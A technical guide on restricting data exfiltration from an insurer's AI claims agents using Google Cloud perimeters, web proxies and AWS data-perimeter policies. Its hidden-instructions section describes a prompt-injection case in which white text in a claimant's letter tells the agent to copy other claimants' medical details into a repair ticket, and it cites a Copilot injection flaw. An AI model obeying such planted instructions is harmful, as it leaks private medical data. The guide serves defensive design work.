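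Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for workplace data, uses data stores to connect to other systems and take actions there, such as sending an email or opening a support ticket. Google Cloud's *Secure your app with VPC Service Controls* says that a perimeter blocks new data stores until an administrator lists the permitted data sources in an organisation policy. A second policy lists any customer-specific domains. Data stores created before the perimeter are exempt from this check. If the insurer had connected a data store to an outside email service during a trial, that connection would keep working until someone deleted the data store.

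The insurer can avoid most of these faults by putting an empty project in the perimeter and building inside it. For a project already in use, the insurer should list the agents, subscriptions and data stores with their creation dates, and replace every one that is older than the perimeter. Google tells customers to join the perimeter first, but doesn't distinguish between a dry run and an enforced perimeter. An agent deployed during the dry run might therefore be unprotected, so it is safest to deploy it again after enforcement begins.

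### AI features that a perimeter disables or changes

Several features behave differently even when the insurer does everything in the right order:

| Feature | Inside a perimeter | Alternative or extra set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Live fetching of web pages by a model | Disabled | Put approved pages in a bucket inside the perimeter |
| Request and response logging | Not available | Have the application keep its own log inside the perimeter |
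| One-click public deployment from Model Garden, Google's model catalogue | Not supported | Deploy to a private endpoint |
| Model tuning | Supported for listed models only | Check the model before preparing the data |
| Data labelling | Outside labellers need permission to connect | Add their addresses to an access level |
| Pipeline components that download packages | The download fails | Build the packages into the container image |
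| Custom kernels in Workbench, a notebook service | Need a DNS exception | Send `*.notebooks.googleusercontent.com` to the private range |
| Firebase AI Logic, which lets phone and web apps call models | The apps are always outside | Write an ingress rule, or call Agent Platform from a server inside |
| Data Engineering Agent, which builds data pipelines | Needs five services on the same restricted list | Restrict Gemini Data Analytics, Dataform, BigQuery, Knowledge Catalog and Cloud Storage |

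Most of these limits are only inconvenient, but some close a route for data to leave. The URL context tool lets a model read web pages whose addresses appear in a prompt. A live request to an outside server can carry data in the address, so a misled model could leak a claimant's details by opening a page. Google therefore disables live fetching. According to Google Cloud's *URL context*, the tool also draws on an index that may be out of date. If a model inside the perimeter still answers from that index, its information could be old.

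The lack of request and response logging makes an investigation harder. If someone suspects that a letter misled the claims agent, investigators will first need to examine the agent's requests to the model and the model's responses. The insurer's application can write both to a BigQuery table in `claims-data`. The table will contain extracts from medical reports, so access to it must be as restricted as access to the reports.

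Google Cloud lists support for tuning the Gemini 2.5 family, the `textembedding-gecko` family, `text-bison` for PaLM 2, and the older language models BERT and T5, but no later Gemini family. The same page lists tuning of open models as a feature that a perimeter can cover, without naming the models. A team that wants to tune any other model should run a small job with invented claims inside the perimeter before committing to that model.

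The exception for Workbench weakens the network controls. The DNS record covers a single domain, but notebooks can't use it unless the firewall also allows the private range, which reopens the route to unsupported services. The insurer should avoid custom kernels on machines that can read claims data. If data scientists need them, the notebooks should be on a separate subnet, and the firewall exception should apply only to that subnet.

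### Internet access while Google builds a function

The insurer might write a small program that starts the indexing job whenever a new letter arrives, and run it on Cloud Run functions. To deploy it, Google copies the source code to a bucket. Cloud Build then downloads the packages the program needs and builds a container image.

Cloud Build has unlimited internet access during this step by default. According to Google Cloud, its machines run in a Google-owned project outside the perimeter, even when the customer's project is inside. The build fails until an ingress rule or access level allows its service account through the perimeter. After that, a machine with open internet access can read whatever the account can read.

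Google's main concern is the source code. The risk is greater if the build account can also read the claims documents, because a malicious package could copy them during the build. Google Cloud's *Build process overview* notes that projects created before July 2024 use an older build account whose permissions may be too broad. For some configurations, the overview also tells customers to let two service accounts call every method of Cloud Storage and Cloud Logging, so only IAM limits what those accounts can read.

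The remedy is to use a private pool, a set of build machines that can work within the perimeter, and a separate account for the build:

```
gcloud functions deploy start-indexing \
  --gen2 --region=REGION --runtime=RUNTIME \
  --entry-point=main --source=. --trigger-http \
  --build-worker-pool=POOL_NAME \
  --build-service-account=projects/claims-ai/serviceAccounts/SA_EMAIL
```

The build account needs three roles, which let it write logs, store images and read files. An IAM condition can limit the file-reading role to the buckets that hold function source code, so the account can't open medical reports. Builds in the perimeter can't write to Cloud Build's default log bucket, so the insurer has to choose another place for the logs.

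A private pool doesn't guarantee isolation. Some Google products require a pool with public internet access, so the insurer should check that setting on any pool it shares with those products. A developer can also return to the default pool by adding `--clear-build-worker-pool` to a later deployment. Google advises customers to let only trusted developers deploy functions, which is sensible even with a private pool.

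### Gemini Cloud Assist and the withdrawal of support

On 9 April 2026, Google announced that it would withdraw perimeter support for Gemini Cloud Assist's investigations, which look for the cause of a fault in a customer's cloud systems. The withdrawal took effect four days later, on 13 April, but turned out to be temporary.

Google Cloud's *Deprecated VPC Service Controls support for Gemini Cloud Assist investigations* explains that Google blocked investigations inside perimeters because it was adding components that didn't yet support perimeters and could have leaked data. The block applied whether or not the customer had restricted the feature's API. Customers using perimeters lost the feature, but no data was exposed, which is the better way to resolve such a conflict.

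Support returned on 4 August, about sixteen weeks later, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes*. Google Cloud now marks the shutdown notice as obsolete. Customers who moved their investigations outside a perimeter in April can bring them back, although support is still in preview. Since 10 April, customers have also needed a Premium Support contract or approval from Google's account team to run an investigation.

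During the shutdown, Google also moved the assistant's chat feature from `cloudaicompanion.googleapis.com` to `geminicloudassist.googleapis.com`. On 16 April it automatically enabled the second API in projects that had recently used the chat, so customers who had restricted only the first API had to restrict the second as well. Comparing enabled APIs with the restricted list each week would find this kind of gap.

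Such comparisons need to be repeated regularly, because Google Cloud published more than two dozen notices of new or upgraded perimeter support between January and early September 2026. If a project is already in a perimeter, the restored assistant, Gemini Cloud Assist, still can't be turned on in the web console, because the console also tries to enable the App Optimize API, which perimeters don't support. The `gcloud` command-line tool can enable the assistant without that API.

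## Internet access for agents, tools and package installs

Google Cloud defines an egress rule as opening the perimeter to Google Cloud resources, not to websites or other companies' servers. An agent deployed inside the perimeter also has no internet access by default, so if it needs a web page, an outside tool server or a software package, the insurer has to set up an outbound internet connection and control it separately.

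Suppose the weather agent, which checks storm claims against weather records, also needs current flood warnings from a public site, `api.floods.example`. An administrator cannot specify that site in an egress rule.

### A route through a proxy

Google Cloud recommends sending this traffic through the customer's own network to a proxy, a server that makes requests on behalf of other programs. Google Cloud's *Multi-agent private networking patterns* divides the work in the same way, with a proxy for the internet and a perimeter for Google's APIs. The proxy can be software such as Squid or Envoy on a virtual machine, or Google's managed service, Secure Web Proxy. Google's *Agent Engine (ADK) PSC SWP Integration*, a tutorial, uses the managed service. The insurer's version would work like this:

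1. The agent addresses its request to the proxy, and the traffic enters `claims-net` through a network attachment.
2. A firewall rule lets the agent's subnet connect to the proxy. The rules already on `claims-net` block everything else except Google's restricted range and any internal servers with their own exceptions.
3. The proxy compares the requested host name with a list of approved hosts.
4. If the host is on the list, the request leaves through Cloud NAT.

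The claims agent already uses the subnet 10.40.0.0/28. The weather agent should have its own attachment and subnet, so that the firewall and the proxy can distinguish the two agents by address:

```
gcloud compute firewall-rules create weather-agent-to-proxy \
  --network=claims-net --direction=EGRESS --action=ALLOW \
  --rules=tcp:8888 --source-ranges=10.40.0.16/28 \
  --destination-ranges=10.40.2.5/32 \
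  --priority=900 --enable-logging
```

The proxy's rule then names the site and the subnet:

```yaml
name: projects/claims-ai/locations/REGION/gatewaySecurityPolicies/agent-web/rules/floods
enabled: true
priority: 10
basicProfile: ALLOW
sessionMatcher: "host() == 'api.floods.example' && inIpRange(source.ip, '10.40.0.16/28')"
```

According to Google Cloud's *Rule evaluation order*, Secure Web Proxy denies any request that matches no rule, so the rule list needs no final "deny" entry.

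The agent's code has to use the proxy explicitly. In the tutorial, the developer passes the proxy's address to the library that makes web requests. If a developer later adds a tool that doesn't use this setting, the tool will try to connect directly and the firewall will block it. Configuring the tool to use the proxy fixes this without loosening the firewall.

Cloud NAT also needs a route to the internet, which `claims-net` lacks if the insurer deleted its default route. If the proxy runs on a virtual machine, the insurer can create a default route that applies only to machines with a particular network tag, and give only the proxy that tag. The insurer should also limit Cloud NAT to the proxy's subnet.

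Two of the tutorial's rules are too loose to copy. The tutorial describes the first as allowing only GET requests, which normally fetch data, but the file that readers create checks only the host, so it also allows uploads. The other rule admits a notebook machine by its address and doesn't restrict the host, so the notebook can reach any site on the internet.

### What the proxy can record

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses. A program that sends encrypted traffic through a proxy first makes a CONNECT request, which asks the proxy to open a tunnel to a host. The proxy can approve or deny the tunnel, but it can't read what passes through unless it decrypts the traffic. The sample log entries in Google Cloud's *Logs and metrics* show only the destination's host and port for a denied CONNECT request, but show the method and full address for a decrypted request.

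| Detail | Encrypted tunnel | Decrypted request |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's address | Recorded | Recorded |
| Destination host | Recorded | Recorded |
| Method, such as GET or POST | Only CONNECT | Recorded |
| Path and search terms in the address | Hidden | Recorded |
| Size of an upload | Hidden | Recorded |
| Content of an upload | Hidden | Not recorded |

Request size is a useful warning sign. A flood-warning request should be a few hundred bytes long, so one of several megabytes needs investigating, even though the log doesn't show its content. According to Google Cloud's *View proxy transaction logs*, the logged URL includes the query string, the part after the question mark. If an agent puts a claimant's name there, the log will contain the name, so the insurer should restrict access to it as well.

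The two pages give different searches for denied requests. One looks for the action `DENIED`, and the other looks for `DENY` in a different field. The first matches Google's sample entries. An alert built on the wrong search would never go off, so the insurer should test the alert by requesting an unapproved site.

The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to read more than the host name. Google Cloud's *TLS inspection overview* explains that Secure Web Proxy makes one encrypted connection with the client and another with the website. It creates a temporary certificate in the website's name, signed by the customer's private certificate authority, and presents it to the client. The proxy then reads the request, applies its rules and encrypts it again for the website.

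The client accepts that certificate only if it trusts the insurer's certificate authority, so the insurer has to install its root certificate in the agent's container. Some programs accept only a certificate or authority fixed in their code, so they drop the connection. The insurer can exempt the hosts these programs connect to from decryption, but then the proxy checks only host names for those connections.

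A rule about methods or paths also needs the setting `tlsInspectionEnabled: true`. Without it, Google Cloud skips the rule for encrypted traffic. Skipping an "allow" rule is harmless because the request fails and someone reports it. But if an administrator writes a rule to deny uploads and forgets the setting, a later rule that approves the host will let the uploads through.

Rule order can cause the same problem. If a rule that approves a host without decryption comes first, the proxy opens a tunnel and never reaches the rule about uploads. The tunnel can carry any TCP traffic, not only web requests.

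The flood-warning site belongs to one organisation, so checking its host name may be enough. Decryption is worth the effort for sites where many customers have accounts.

### Why a host list is weaker than a perimeter rule

An egress rule for the partner's model file specifies project 9999, which has one owner. A host list can't be that specific when a provider serves all its customers from one hostname. For example, github.com hosts both the insurer's repositories and those of strangers. If the proxy allows github.com so that an agent can read the insurer's code, a hijacked agent can also send claims documents to a stranger's repository.

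Praetorian's customer had the same problem with Cloud Storage. The remedy is to keep Google's own services off the proxy's allowlist and send Cloud Storage calls to the restricted range, where the perimeter checks who owns the bucket. Adding `*.googleapis.com` to the allowlist would also make the developer Gemini API reachable again.

Other companies' services need a check on the account as well as the host:

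| Remedy | What it checks | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approved path | The account name in the web address | Services that identify the account by a key |
| Tenant restriction | The organisation that the caller's account belongs to | Providers that don't offer it |
| Gateway that holds the credentials | Which credential goes with the request | Gateways that let the agent supply its own |

#### Approved paths

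GitHub puts the owner's name in the address of each repository, so the proxy can approve only the insurer's:

```yaml
priority: 20
basicProfile: ALLOW
sessionMatcher: "host() == 'github.com'"
tlsInspectionEnabled: true
applicationMatcher: "request.url().startsWith('github.com/insurer-example/')"
```

Without the final slash, the rule would also allow `github.com/insurer-example-2`, which anyone could register. Google's sample rule for one repository omits the slash, so it also covers the owner's other repositories whose names start the same way. The sample also applies to all hosts, which makes the proxy decrypt unrelated traffic. Google recommends adding the host condition.

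URL paths don't distinguish between accounts on a service such as a hosted language model, where every customer sends requests to the same address and a key in the request identifies the account.

#### Tenant restrictions

With a tenant restriction, the proxy adds a header (a labelled line of information in a web request) that lists the customer's approved organisations, and the provider refuses accounts from any organisation not on the list. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a check that covers API keys as well as people signing in, so a hijacked agent on the insurer's network couldn't use a key from an unlisted organisation to send documents to Claude.

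Providers restrict different kinds of access. GitHub's restriction covers the website, the API and the git program (*Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises*, 2025), but GitHub controls access to its Copilot assistant separately. OpenAI's *Corporate network controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes users logging in to ChatGPT workspaces, so the insurer shouldn't assume that the restriction also covers a program with an API key. Google Cloud's restriction covers requests to its supported services (*Configure organization restrictions*).

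| Provider | Header | What the header lists |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `anthropic-allowed-org-ids` | Organisations |
| GitHub | `sec-GitHub-allowed-enterprise` | Up to 20 enterprise accounts |
| OpenAI | `ChatGPT-Allowed-Workspace-Id` | ChatGPT workspaces |
| Google Cloud | `X-Goog-Allowed-Resources` | Google Cloud organisations |

The proxy must decrypt a request before it can add the header. It must also replace any header of the same name that the agent supplied, or a hijacked agent could list the stranger's organisation. Anthropic and Google Cloud both tell administrators to overwrite the value. Secure Web Proxy can match on headers, but before relying on this remedy, the insurer should confirm that its chosen proxy can insert them.

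Google's header could help most on the claims analysts' laptops, which are outside the perimeter. If their traffic goes through a company proxy, the header can stop an analyst from uploading query results to a personal Google Cloud account. The `strict` option restricts every type of request, while `cloudStorageReadAllowed` still lets people read from other organisations' buckets, because many websites keep images and other files in public buckets.

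#### Gateways that hold the credentials

A gateway can add the credential after the request leaves the agent. The blog of the open-source project agentgateway (2026) describes a gateway that exchanges the agent's own token for one that the outside service accepts. The agent never sees the second token, so a hidden instruction can't make the agent reveal it. GitHub, Slack and Salesforce don't accept such exchanges from a company's login system, so a user has to consent once in a browser, and the gateway stores the resulting token.

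An agent that can't see the insurer's credential can still use someone else's. If a document contains a stranger's key, the agent can put that key in its request. The gateway therefore has to remove any credential the agent supplies and insert the approved one, and the insurer should test this with a key from a second account.

Google's similarly named product, Agent Gateway, blocks an agent's outgoing connections unless a policy allows that agent to reach the destination. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* says that when agents use the gateway with Gemini Enterprise, it decrypts users' credentials and the agent never has access to them. The insurer shouldn't assume the same protection, because its agents run on Agent Runtime, where an agent generally retrieves the keys it needs from a credential store called the auth manager. Google's *Agent Identity Auth Manager for ADK* marked the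 store as a preview in July 2026.

Agent Gateway still gives the insurer rules for each agent, which a proxy that sorts callers by subnet can't do as neatly. Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway* lists several conditions:

- The gateway can't govern agents created before 29 April 2026.
- All agents in the same project and region must use the same outgoing gateway.
- Host names must match exactly, so the insurer has to approve each variant of the Google addresses that its agents use for logging, models and other basic functions.
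- Turning on the gateway for an agent makes one of Google's threat detection services unavailable for that agent.

An organisation policy can require every new agent to use an approved gateway. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* says that perimeter rules apply to the gateway's traffic when an administrator routes that traffic through the customer's own network. The insurer should choose that routing.

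### Package installs that time out

Pipelines often fail soon after a project joins a perimeter, with the message `Connection to pypi.org timed out`. Each pipeline step runs in a container. When the container starts, it checks for the packages the step needs and tries to download any missing ones from PyPI, the Python Package Index, which is the public site most Python programs install packages from. The download times out because the perimeter leaves the step with no route to PyPI.

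The failure can occur even when a team's code lists no packages, because each step's container also needs `kfp`, the Kubeflow Pipelines package that defines the pipeline, and tries to download it by default.

Allowing PyPI through the proxy is a poor fix. Anyone can publish a package there, and a malicious one would run with the pipeline's permission to read claims documents. The proxy would also need entries for both pypi.org, which hosts the index, and files.pythonhosted.org, which hosts the files.

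Google Cloud gives two better repairs. One is to build the packages into the container image beforehand and tell the pipeline not to install `kfp` again:

```python
@component(
    base_image='REGION-docker.pkg.dev/claims-ai/images/indexing:1.4',
    install_kfp_package=False,
)
def index_letters():
    ...
```

The other is to keep approved packages in a private repository in Artifact Registry and install from there:

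```python
@dsl.component(
    packages_to_install=['pypdf'],
    pip_index_urls=['https://REGION-python.pkg.dev/claims-ai/approved/simple'],
)
def index_letters():
    ...
```

The repository must contain `kfp` and all the listed packages' dependencies, or the install will still fail. The pipeline's service account needs permission to read the repository, and `pkg.dev` needs its own DNS zone, as it does for container images.

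Google recommends prebuilt images for production. Every run then uses the same packages, and the job doesn't have to download anything while it has access to claims data, but the team must rebuild the image for each change. A private repository suits data scientists who try new packages often.

Either way, some machine has to fetch the packages from the internet. The insurer can fetch and scan them in `build`, which holds no claims data. A narrow ingress rule can then let one account upload the approved images or packages to `claims-ai`.

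### Hidden instructions and approved destinations

Suppose the claims agent can book repairs through a contractor's ticket system. The insurer has approved the host, restricted the account and put the credential in a gateway. A claimant then sends a letter and, in a sentence in tiny white type, tells the agent to copy medical details from other claims into the repair ticket. The agent reads the letter as text, and the model may treat the sentence as an instruction.

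If the agent obeys, every network control will allow the request, because the agent, the account and the destination are all correct. The contractor's staff, and anyone else who can open the ticket, can then read the medical details. The signs are in the agent's behaviour, such as reading several claims to book one repair or writing a much longer ticket than usual.

In June 2025, Microsoft documented a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for workplace documents and email. In its advisory for CVE-2025-32711, Microsoft attributed the flaw to command injection, meaning that outside text could act as an instruction and lead the assistant to disclose information. Microsoft fixed the flaw in the service itself, so customers had nothing to install.

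The insurer can't count on the model to ignore every such instruction, so it should limit what an obedient agent could do:

| Limit | Effect | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Access only to the claim being handled | The agent can't read other claimants' reports | Details of that claim |
| Fixed fields in the ticket, such as trade and date | There is no space for a medical report | A few misused values |
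| Read-only tools | The agent can't create tickets or send email | Data in a search query |
| Staff approval before sending | A person can stop the ticket | Anything that person misses |
| Automatic screening of outgoing text | The filter blocks data it recognises | Data in a form it doesn't recognise |

Limiting the agent to one claim helps most, because it reduces the possible loss from the whole archive to a single file. The insurer's application should pass the claim number to the lookup tool so that the model can't choose a different one, and the agent's own identity should have no direct permission to read the tables. An instruction in the prompt to "use only this claim" won't enforce the limit.

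The next priority is to limit tools to fixed fields. If the ticket tool accepts only a claim reference, a trade from a list and a date, the agent can book a plumber but has no field in which to paste a report. If the contractor needs a description of the damage, a staff member can approve that text.

An agent with read-only access can still leak data, because a search on an outside site can reveal a claimant's name and diagnosis to the site's owner. But read-only access removes the easiest ways to send a whole document. Bhangale gives the example of an agent that may read data through a Google Workspace tool server but may not send email.

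The perimeter's tool conditions don't cover other companies' MCP servers, but Agent Gateway reads MCP requests and can restrict access to specific tools on those servers. It can also pass outgoing requests to Model Armor for screening. The gateway can't identify which tool made an ordinary web request, so the insurer has to build any limit on the tool into its code.

The claims agent reads letters from strangers and confidential reports, so it shouldn't have open access to websites. The flood-warning connection is better given to the weather agent. A false instruction on the flood-warning site could make that agent give a wrong answer about a storm, but the agent has no medical reports to send.

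## Building a data perimeter on AWS

An AWS customer builds the perimeter from several permission policies, because AWS has no single perimeter object to which an administrator can add projects. Together, the policies enforce the three conditions in AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters*: trusted identities, trusted resources and expected networks. As with Google's perimeters, a request that meets these conditions still needs an ordinary IAM permission.

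Suppose the insurer runs its claims assistant on AWS instead of Google Cloud. Its data and programs are in AWS accounts, which are roughly equivalent to Google Cloud projects, and the accounts belong to one organisation. The claims documents are in Amazon S3, AWS's file storage, and the assistant sends prompts to a model on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. The assistant runs on a machine in the insurer's VPC under an IAM role, an identity that a program can take on. It reaches both services through VPC endpoints, which are private connections from the VPC to AWS services.

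### Six objectives and three policy types

AWS splits each condition into two objectives. AWS's *Perimeter overview* matches each objective to a policy type and to condition keys, which are facts about a request that a policy can test:

| Condition | Objective | Policy | Main condition keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted identities | Only trusted identities can use my resources | Resource control policy | `aws:PrincipalOrgID`, `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService`, `aws:SourceOrgID` |
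| Trusted identities | Only trusted identities can call from my network | Endpoint policy | `aws:PrincipalOrgID`, `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService` |
| Trusted resources | My identities can use only trusted resources | Service control policy | `aws:ResourceOrgID` |
| Trusted resources | Calls from my network can reach only trusted resources | Endpoint policy | `aws:ResourceOrgID` |
| Expected networks | My identities can call only from expected networks | Service control policy | `aws:SourceIp`, `aws:SourceVpc`, `aws:ViaAWSService` |
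| Expected networks | My resources accept calls only from expected networks | Resource control policy | The same three, and `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService` |

A service control policy (SCP) limits what the organisation's identities can do, even with resources that belong to someone else. A resource control policy (RCP) limits what anyone can do with the organisation's resources, including callers from other organisations. An endpoint policy applies to every caller, but only to requests that pass through the endpoint.

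AWS regards two of the six objectives as backups. One is checking the resource in an endpoint policy, which is redundant if only the insurer's identities can call from its network and an SCP confines those identities to the insurer's resources. The other is checking the network in an RCP, which is redundant by the same reasoning. Both are still worth having because SCPs don't restrict identities in the management account, which administers the organisation. RCPs don't protect resources in that account either, so the insurer should keep claims data out of it.

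### Policies for the claims assistant

The fragments below use `ORG_ID` for the insurer's organisation and leave out the lines that surround a complete policy. The first belongs in an SCP and keeps the insurer's identities away from other organisations' resources:

```json
{
  "Sid": "OnlyOurResources",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "NotResource": "arn:aws:bedrock:*::foundation-model/MODEL_ID",
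  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists": { "aws:ResourceOrgID": "ORG_ID" }
  }
}
```

`NotResource` exempts one model from the SCP. AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* shows a foundation model identifier with the owner's account number left blank. The SCP's condition also matches requests with no organisation ID for the resource, so without the exemption the policy could block the assistant's prompts. The insurer should check this in a test account.

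A second SCP statement restricts where the calls can come from:

```json
{
  "Sid": "OnlyFromOurNetworks",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["s3:*", "bedrock:*"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists": { "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-CLAIMS" },
    "NotIpAddressIfExists": { "aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.0/24" },
    "BoolIfExists": { "aws:ViaAWSService": "false" }
  }
}
```

AWS applies a "deny" statement only when all of its conditions are true, so this one denies a call that comes from outside both the claims VPC and head office, and directly from the caller rather than through another AWS service. A request includes a VPC's ID only if it travels through an endpoint in that VPC, so the assistant needs endpoints for both S3 and Bedrock.

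The RCP protects the documents from identities outside the organisation:

```json
{
  "Sid": "OnlyOurIdentities",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists": { "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "ORG_ID" },
    "BoolIfExists": { "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false" }
  }
}
```

SCPs and RCPs that only deny access depend on a broader policy that allows it. AWS supplies `FullAWSAccess` for SCPs and `RCPFullAWSAccess` for RCPs, and the insurer should leave both attached.

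Endpoint policies work the other way round, by listing what may pass. If the customer doesn't supply a policy, AWS attaches one that allows everything. The insurer should replace it on the S3 endpoint:

```json
{
  "Sid": "OurIdentitiesToOurBuckets",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject", "s3:ListBucket"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
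      "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "ORG_ID",
      "aws:ResourceOrgID": "ORG_ID"
    }
  }
}
```

The Bedrock endpoint needs its own policy, which should allow `bedrock:InvokeModel` only on the approved model and only when `aws:PrincipalOrgID` matches the organization's ID. A compromised program then can't use credentials from outside the organization to send documents to Bedrock through that endpoint.

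An endpoint policy should contain the organisation's actual ID. AWS warns against denying requests only when the caller and the resource belong to different organisations, because that would let someone use an outside organisation's credentials to reach that same organisation's bucket. AWS suggests putting the caller and resource condition keys under one `StringNotEquals` operator instead. In a "deny" statement, that blocks a request only if the caller and the resource are both outside the insurer's organisation, which leaves the SCP to stop the insurer's own identities from using outside buckets. The "allow" statement above requires both to be inside.

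### A permitted read and a denied copy

When the assistant reads a claimant's letter, the request goes through the S3 endpoint. The endpoint policy allows the request because the role and the bucket both have the insurer's ID. The SCPs don't block it because the bucket is trusted and the request comes from an expected VPC, and the RCP doesn't block it because the identity is trusted. If the role also has permission for `s3:GetObject`, S3 returns the letter.

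Now suppose a hijacked program sends S3 a request to copy the letter to a stranger's bucket. The read passes as before, but the SCP denies the write and the endpoint policy doesn't allow it, because the destination belongs to another organisation. Even if the stranger's bucket policy allows the assistant's role to write, the "deny" in the SCP overrides it. The RCP doesn't help here because, according to AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)*, it applies only to resources in the customer's own organisation.

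Other requests show why the insurer needs all the policies:

| Request | Resource SCP | Network SCP | RCP | Endpoint policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads a letter | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The assistant writes the letter to a stranger's bucket | **Denies** | Passes | Doesn't apply | **Denies** |
| A program in the VPC writes there with the stranger's credentials | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | **Denies** |
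| A thief on the internet reads a letter with the assistant's credentials | Passes | **Denies** | Passes | Doesn't apply |
| An outside account reads a letter because of a mistake in a bucket policy | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | **Denies** | Doesn't apply |

Only the endpoint policy stops the third request, and only if the request goes through the endpoint. If the VPC also has a route to the internet, the program may be able to bypass the endpoint. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* describes a common case in which an S3 endpoint handles only buckets in its own Region (a geographical group of data centres), and calls to other Regions take another path. The insurer can remove the internet route or send the remaining traffic through a proxy that blocks other Regions. The proxy doesn't have to decrypt the traffic, because most AWS host names include the Region.

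As on Google Cloud, databases inside the VPC, such as those on Amazon RDS, need their own firewall rules and database permissions.

### Exceptions for partners and for AWS's own buckets

The insurer still needs to read the partner's model file, and the resource SCP would block that. AWS recommends adding the partner's bucket to `NotResource` and then checking who owns it in a separate statement:

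```json
{
  "Sid": "PartnerMustOwnBucket",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::partner-models/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists": { "aws:ResourceAccount": "PARTNER_ACCOUNT" }
  }
},
{
  "Sid": "PartnerBucketIsReadOnly",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "NotAction": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::partner-models/*"
}
```

The ownership check guards against a stranger creating a bucket with the same name after the partner deletes the original. AWS's sample adds no further restriction, so it would let the insurer's identities write to the partner's bucket as well as read from it. The second statement above allows only reads. Unlike Google's egress rules, these statements can name a single bucket.

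The S3 endpoint policy needs a matching statement that allows `s3:GetObject` on the partner's bucket. SCPs have supported the full policy language since September 2025, so they can now exempt a named resource. Older AWS guidance says they can't, and recommends exempting a whole type of action instead. Exempting `s3:GetObject` everywhere would let the assistant read from any bucket whose owner permits it, including one that holds a tampered model.

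AWS also uses its own buckets to store files that customers need. For example, Amazon SageMaker AI, a service for training and running models, stores ready-made models in buckets whose names begin with `jumpstart-cache-prod-`. Machines may also download operating system packages from AWS's buckets without signing in, and an endpoint policy that requires the insurer's identities will block those downloads. The insurer should allow `s3:GetObject` on the buckets it needs and keep the identity check for everything else.

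Sample policies can contain exceptions that are easy to overlook. AWS's collection of templates, *data perimeter policy examples*, uses tags, which are labels on identities and resources. Its default endpoint policy lets any of the organisation's identities with the tag `dp:exclude:resource` reach any resource, so anyone who can add that tag can exempt an identity from the resource restriction. Its general network SCPs apply only to identities with the tag `dp:include:network`. If an administrator attaches one without tagging the assistant's role, the role stays unrestricted and no error appears. The insurer should limit who can set these tags and remove the ones it doesn't plan to use.

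### Exceptions for AWS services

AWS services make some requests on a customer's behalf, in two main ways that need different exceptions.

A service may use an identity of its own, called a service principal. CloudTrail, which records API calls, delivers its logs to S3 this way. Its service principal doesn't belong to the insurer's organisation, so the RCP above exempts service principals through `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService`. On its own, that exemption is too wide, because the service could be acting for another customer. A further RCP statement checks this:

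```json
{
  "Sid": "ServicesMustActForUs",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "true" },
    "Null": { "aws:SourceAccount": "false" },
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists": { "aws:SourceOrgID": "ORG_ID" }
  }
}
```

The `Null` line limits the check to requests that identify the account the service is acting for. SCPs don't apply to service principals, so they need no such exception.

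A service may also use the caller's permissions. When an analyst runs a query in Amazon Athena, which searches files in S3, Athena reads the files with the analyst's permissions but from AWS's network. The network SCP would block these reads without its `aws:ViaAWSService` condition.

Adding the same line to the resource SCP would let services such as AWS Service Catalog and AWS Data Exchange write to the AWS-owned buckets they need outside the organisation. But this exception is too broad, because AWS warns that Athena can write to anyone's bucket. The SCP would still block a direct write to a stranger's bucket, but not an Athena query that saved its results there. A sign of this problem is a query whose output location is a bucket that the insurer doesn't recognise.

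AWS's remedy is `aws:CalledVia`, which names the service. An insurer that needs Service Catalog could add this to the conditions of its resource SCP:

```json
"ForAllValues:StringNotEquals": {
  "aws:CalledVia": ["servicecatalog.amazonaws.com"]
}
```

Athena isn't on the list, so the resource SCP still denies its writes to outside buckets. The broad exception can stay in the network SCP, where it waives only the check on where a request comes from, and the resource SCP still checks the destination.

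### Controlling what people can configure

Some requests start in AWS's own network, so the customer's endpoint policies don't cover them. AWS says customers should control these requests through the permissions that govern how services are configured. For example, the insurer can require programs on AWS Lambda, which runs short pieces of code, to connect to its VPC.

Configuration permissions also cover a weakness in `aws:ResourceOrgID`. Suppose an administrator sets up a log group that contains the assistant's prompts to forward its entries to another company's account. The log group belongs to the insurer, so the condition is satisfied, even though the destination is outside. AWS recommends these controls for such settings:

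| Setting | Control |
|---|---|
| Sharing machine images, disk snapshots or database snapshots | Deny the sharing action to everyone except a privileged identity |
| Forwarding logs to another account | Deny the action except to a privileged identity, or remove unapproved destinations automatically |
| Sending events to another account | Limit the destinations with `events:TargetArn` |
| Sharing through AWS Resource Access Manager | Forbid outside recipients with `ram:RequestedAllowsExternalPrincipals` |

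An automatic check can leave a short period in which data flows to the wrong place. The insurer's assistant does not need to share snapshots or forward logs outside the company, so denying those actions is simpler and safer.

### What covers Bedrock and AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents. Its Runtime hosts an agent, its Code Interpreter runs code that an agent writes, and its Browser opens web pages. The insurer might host the claims agent on AgentCore instead of on its own machine.

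| Control | S3 | Bedrock models | AgentCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RCP | Yes | No | No |
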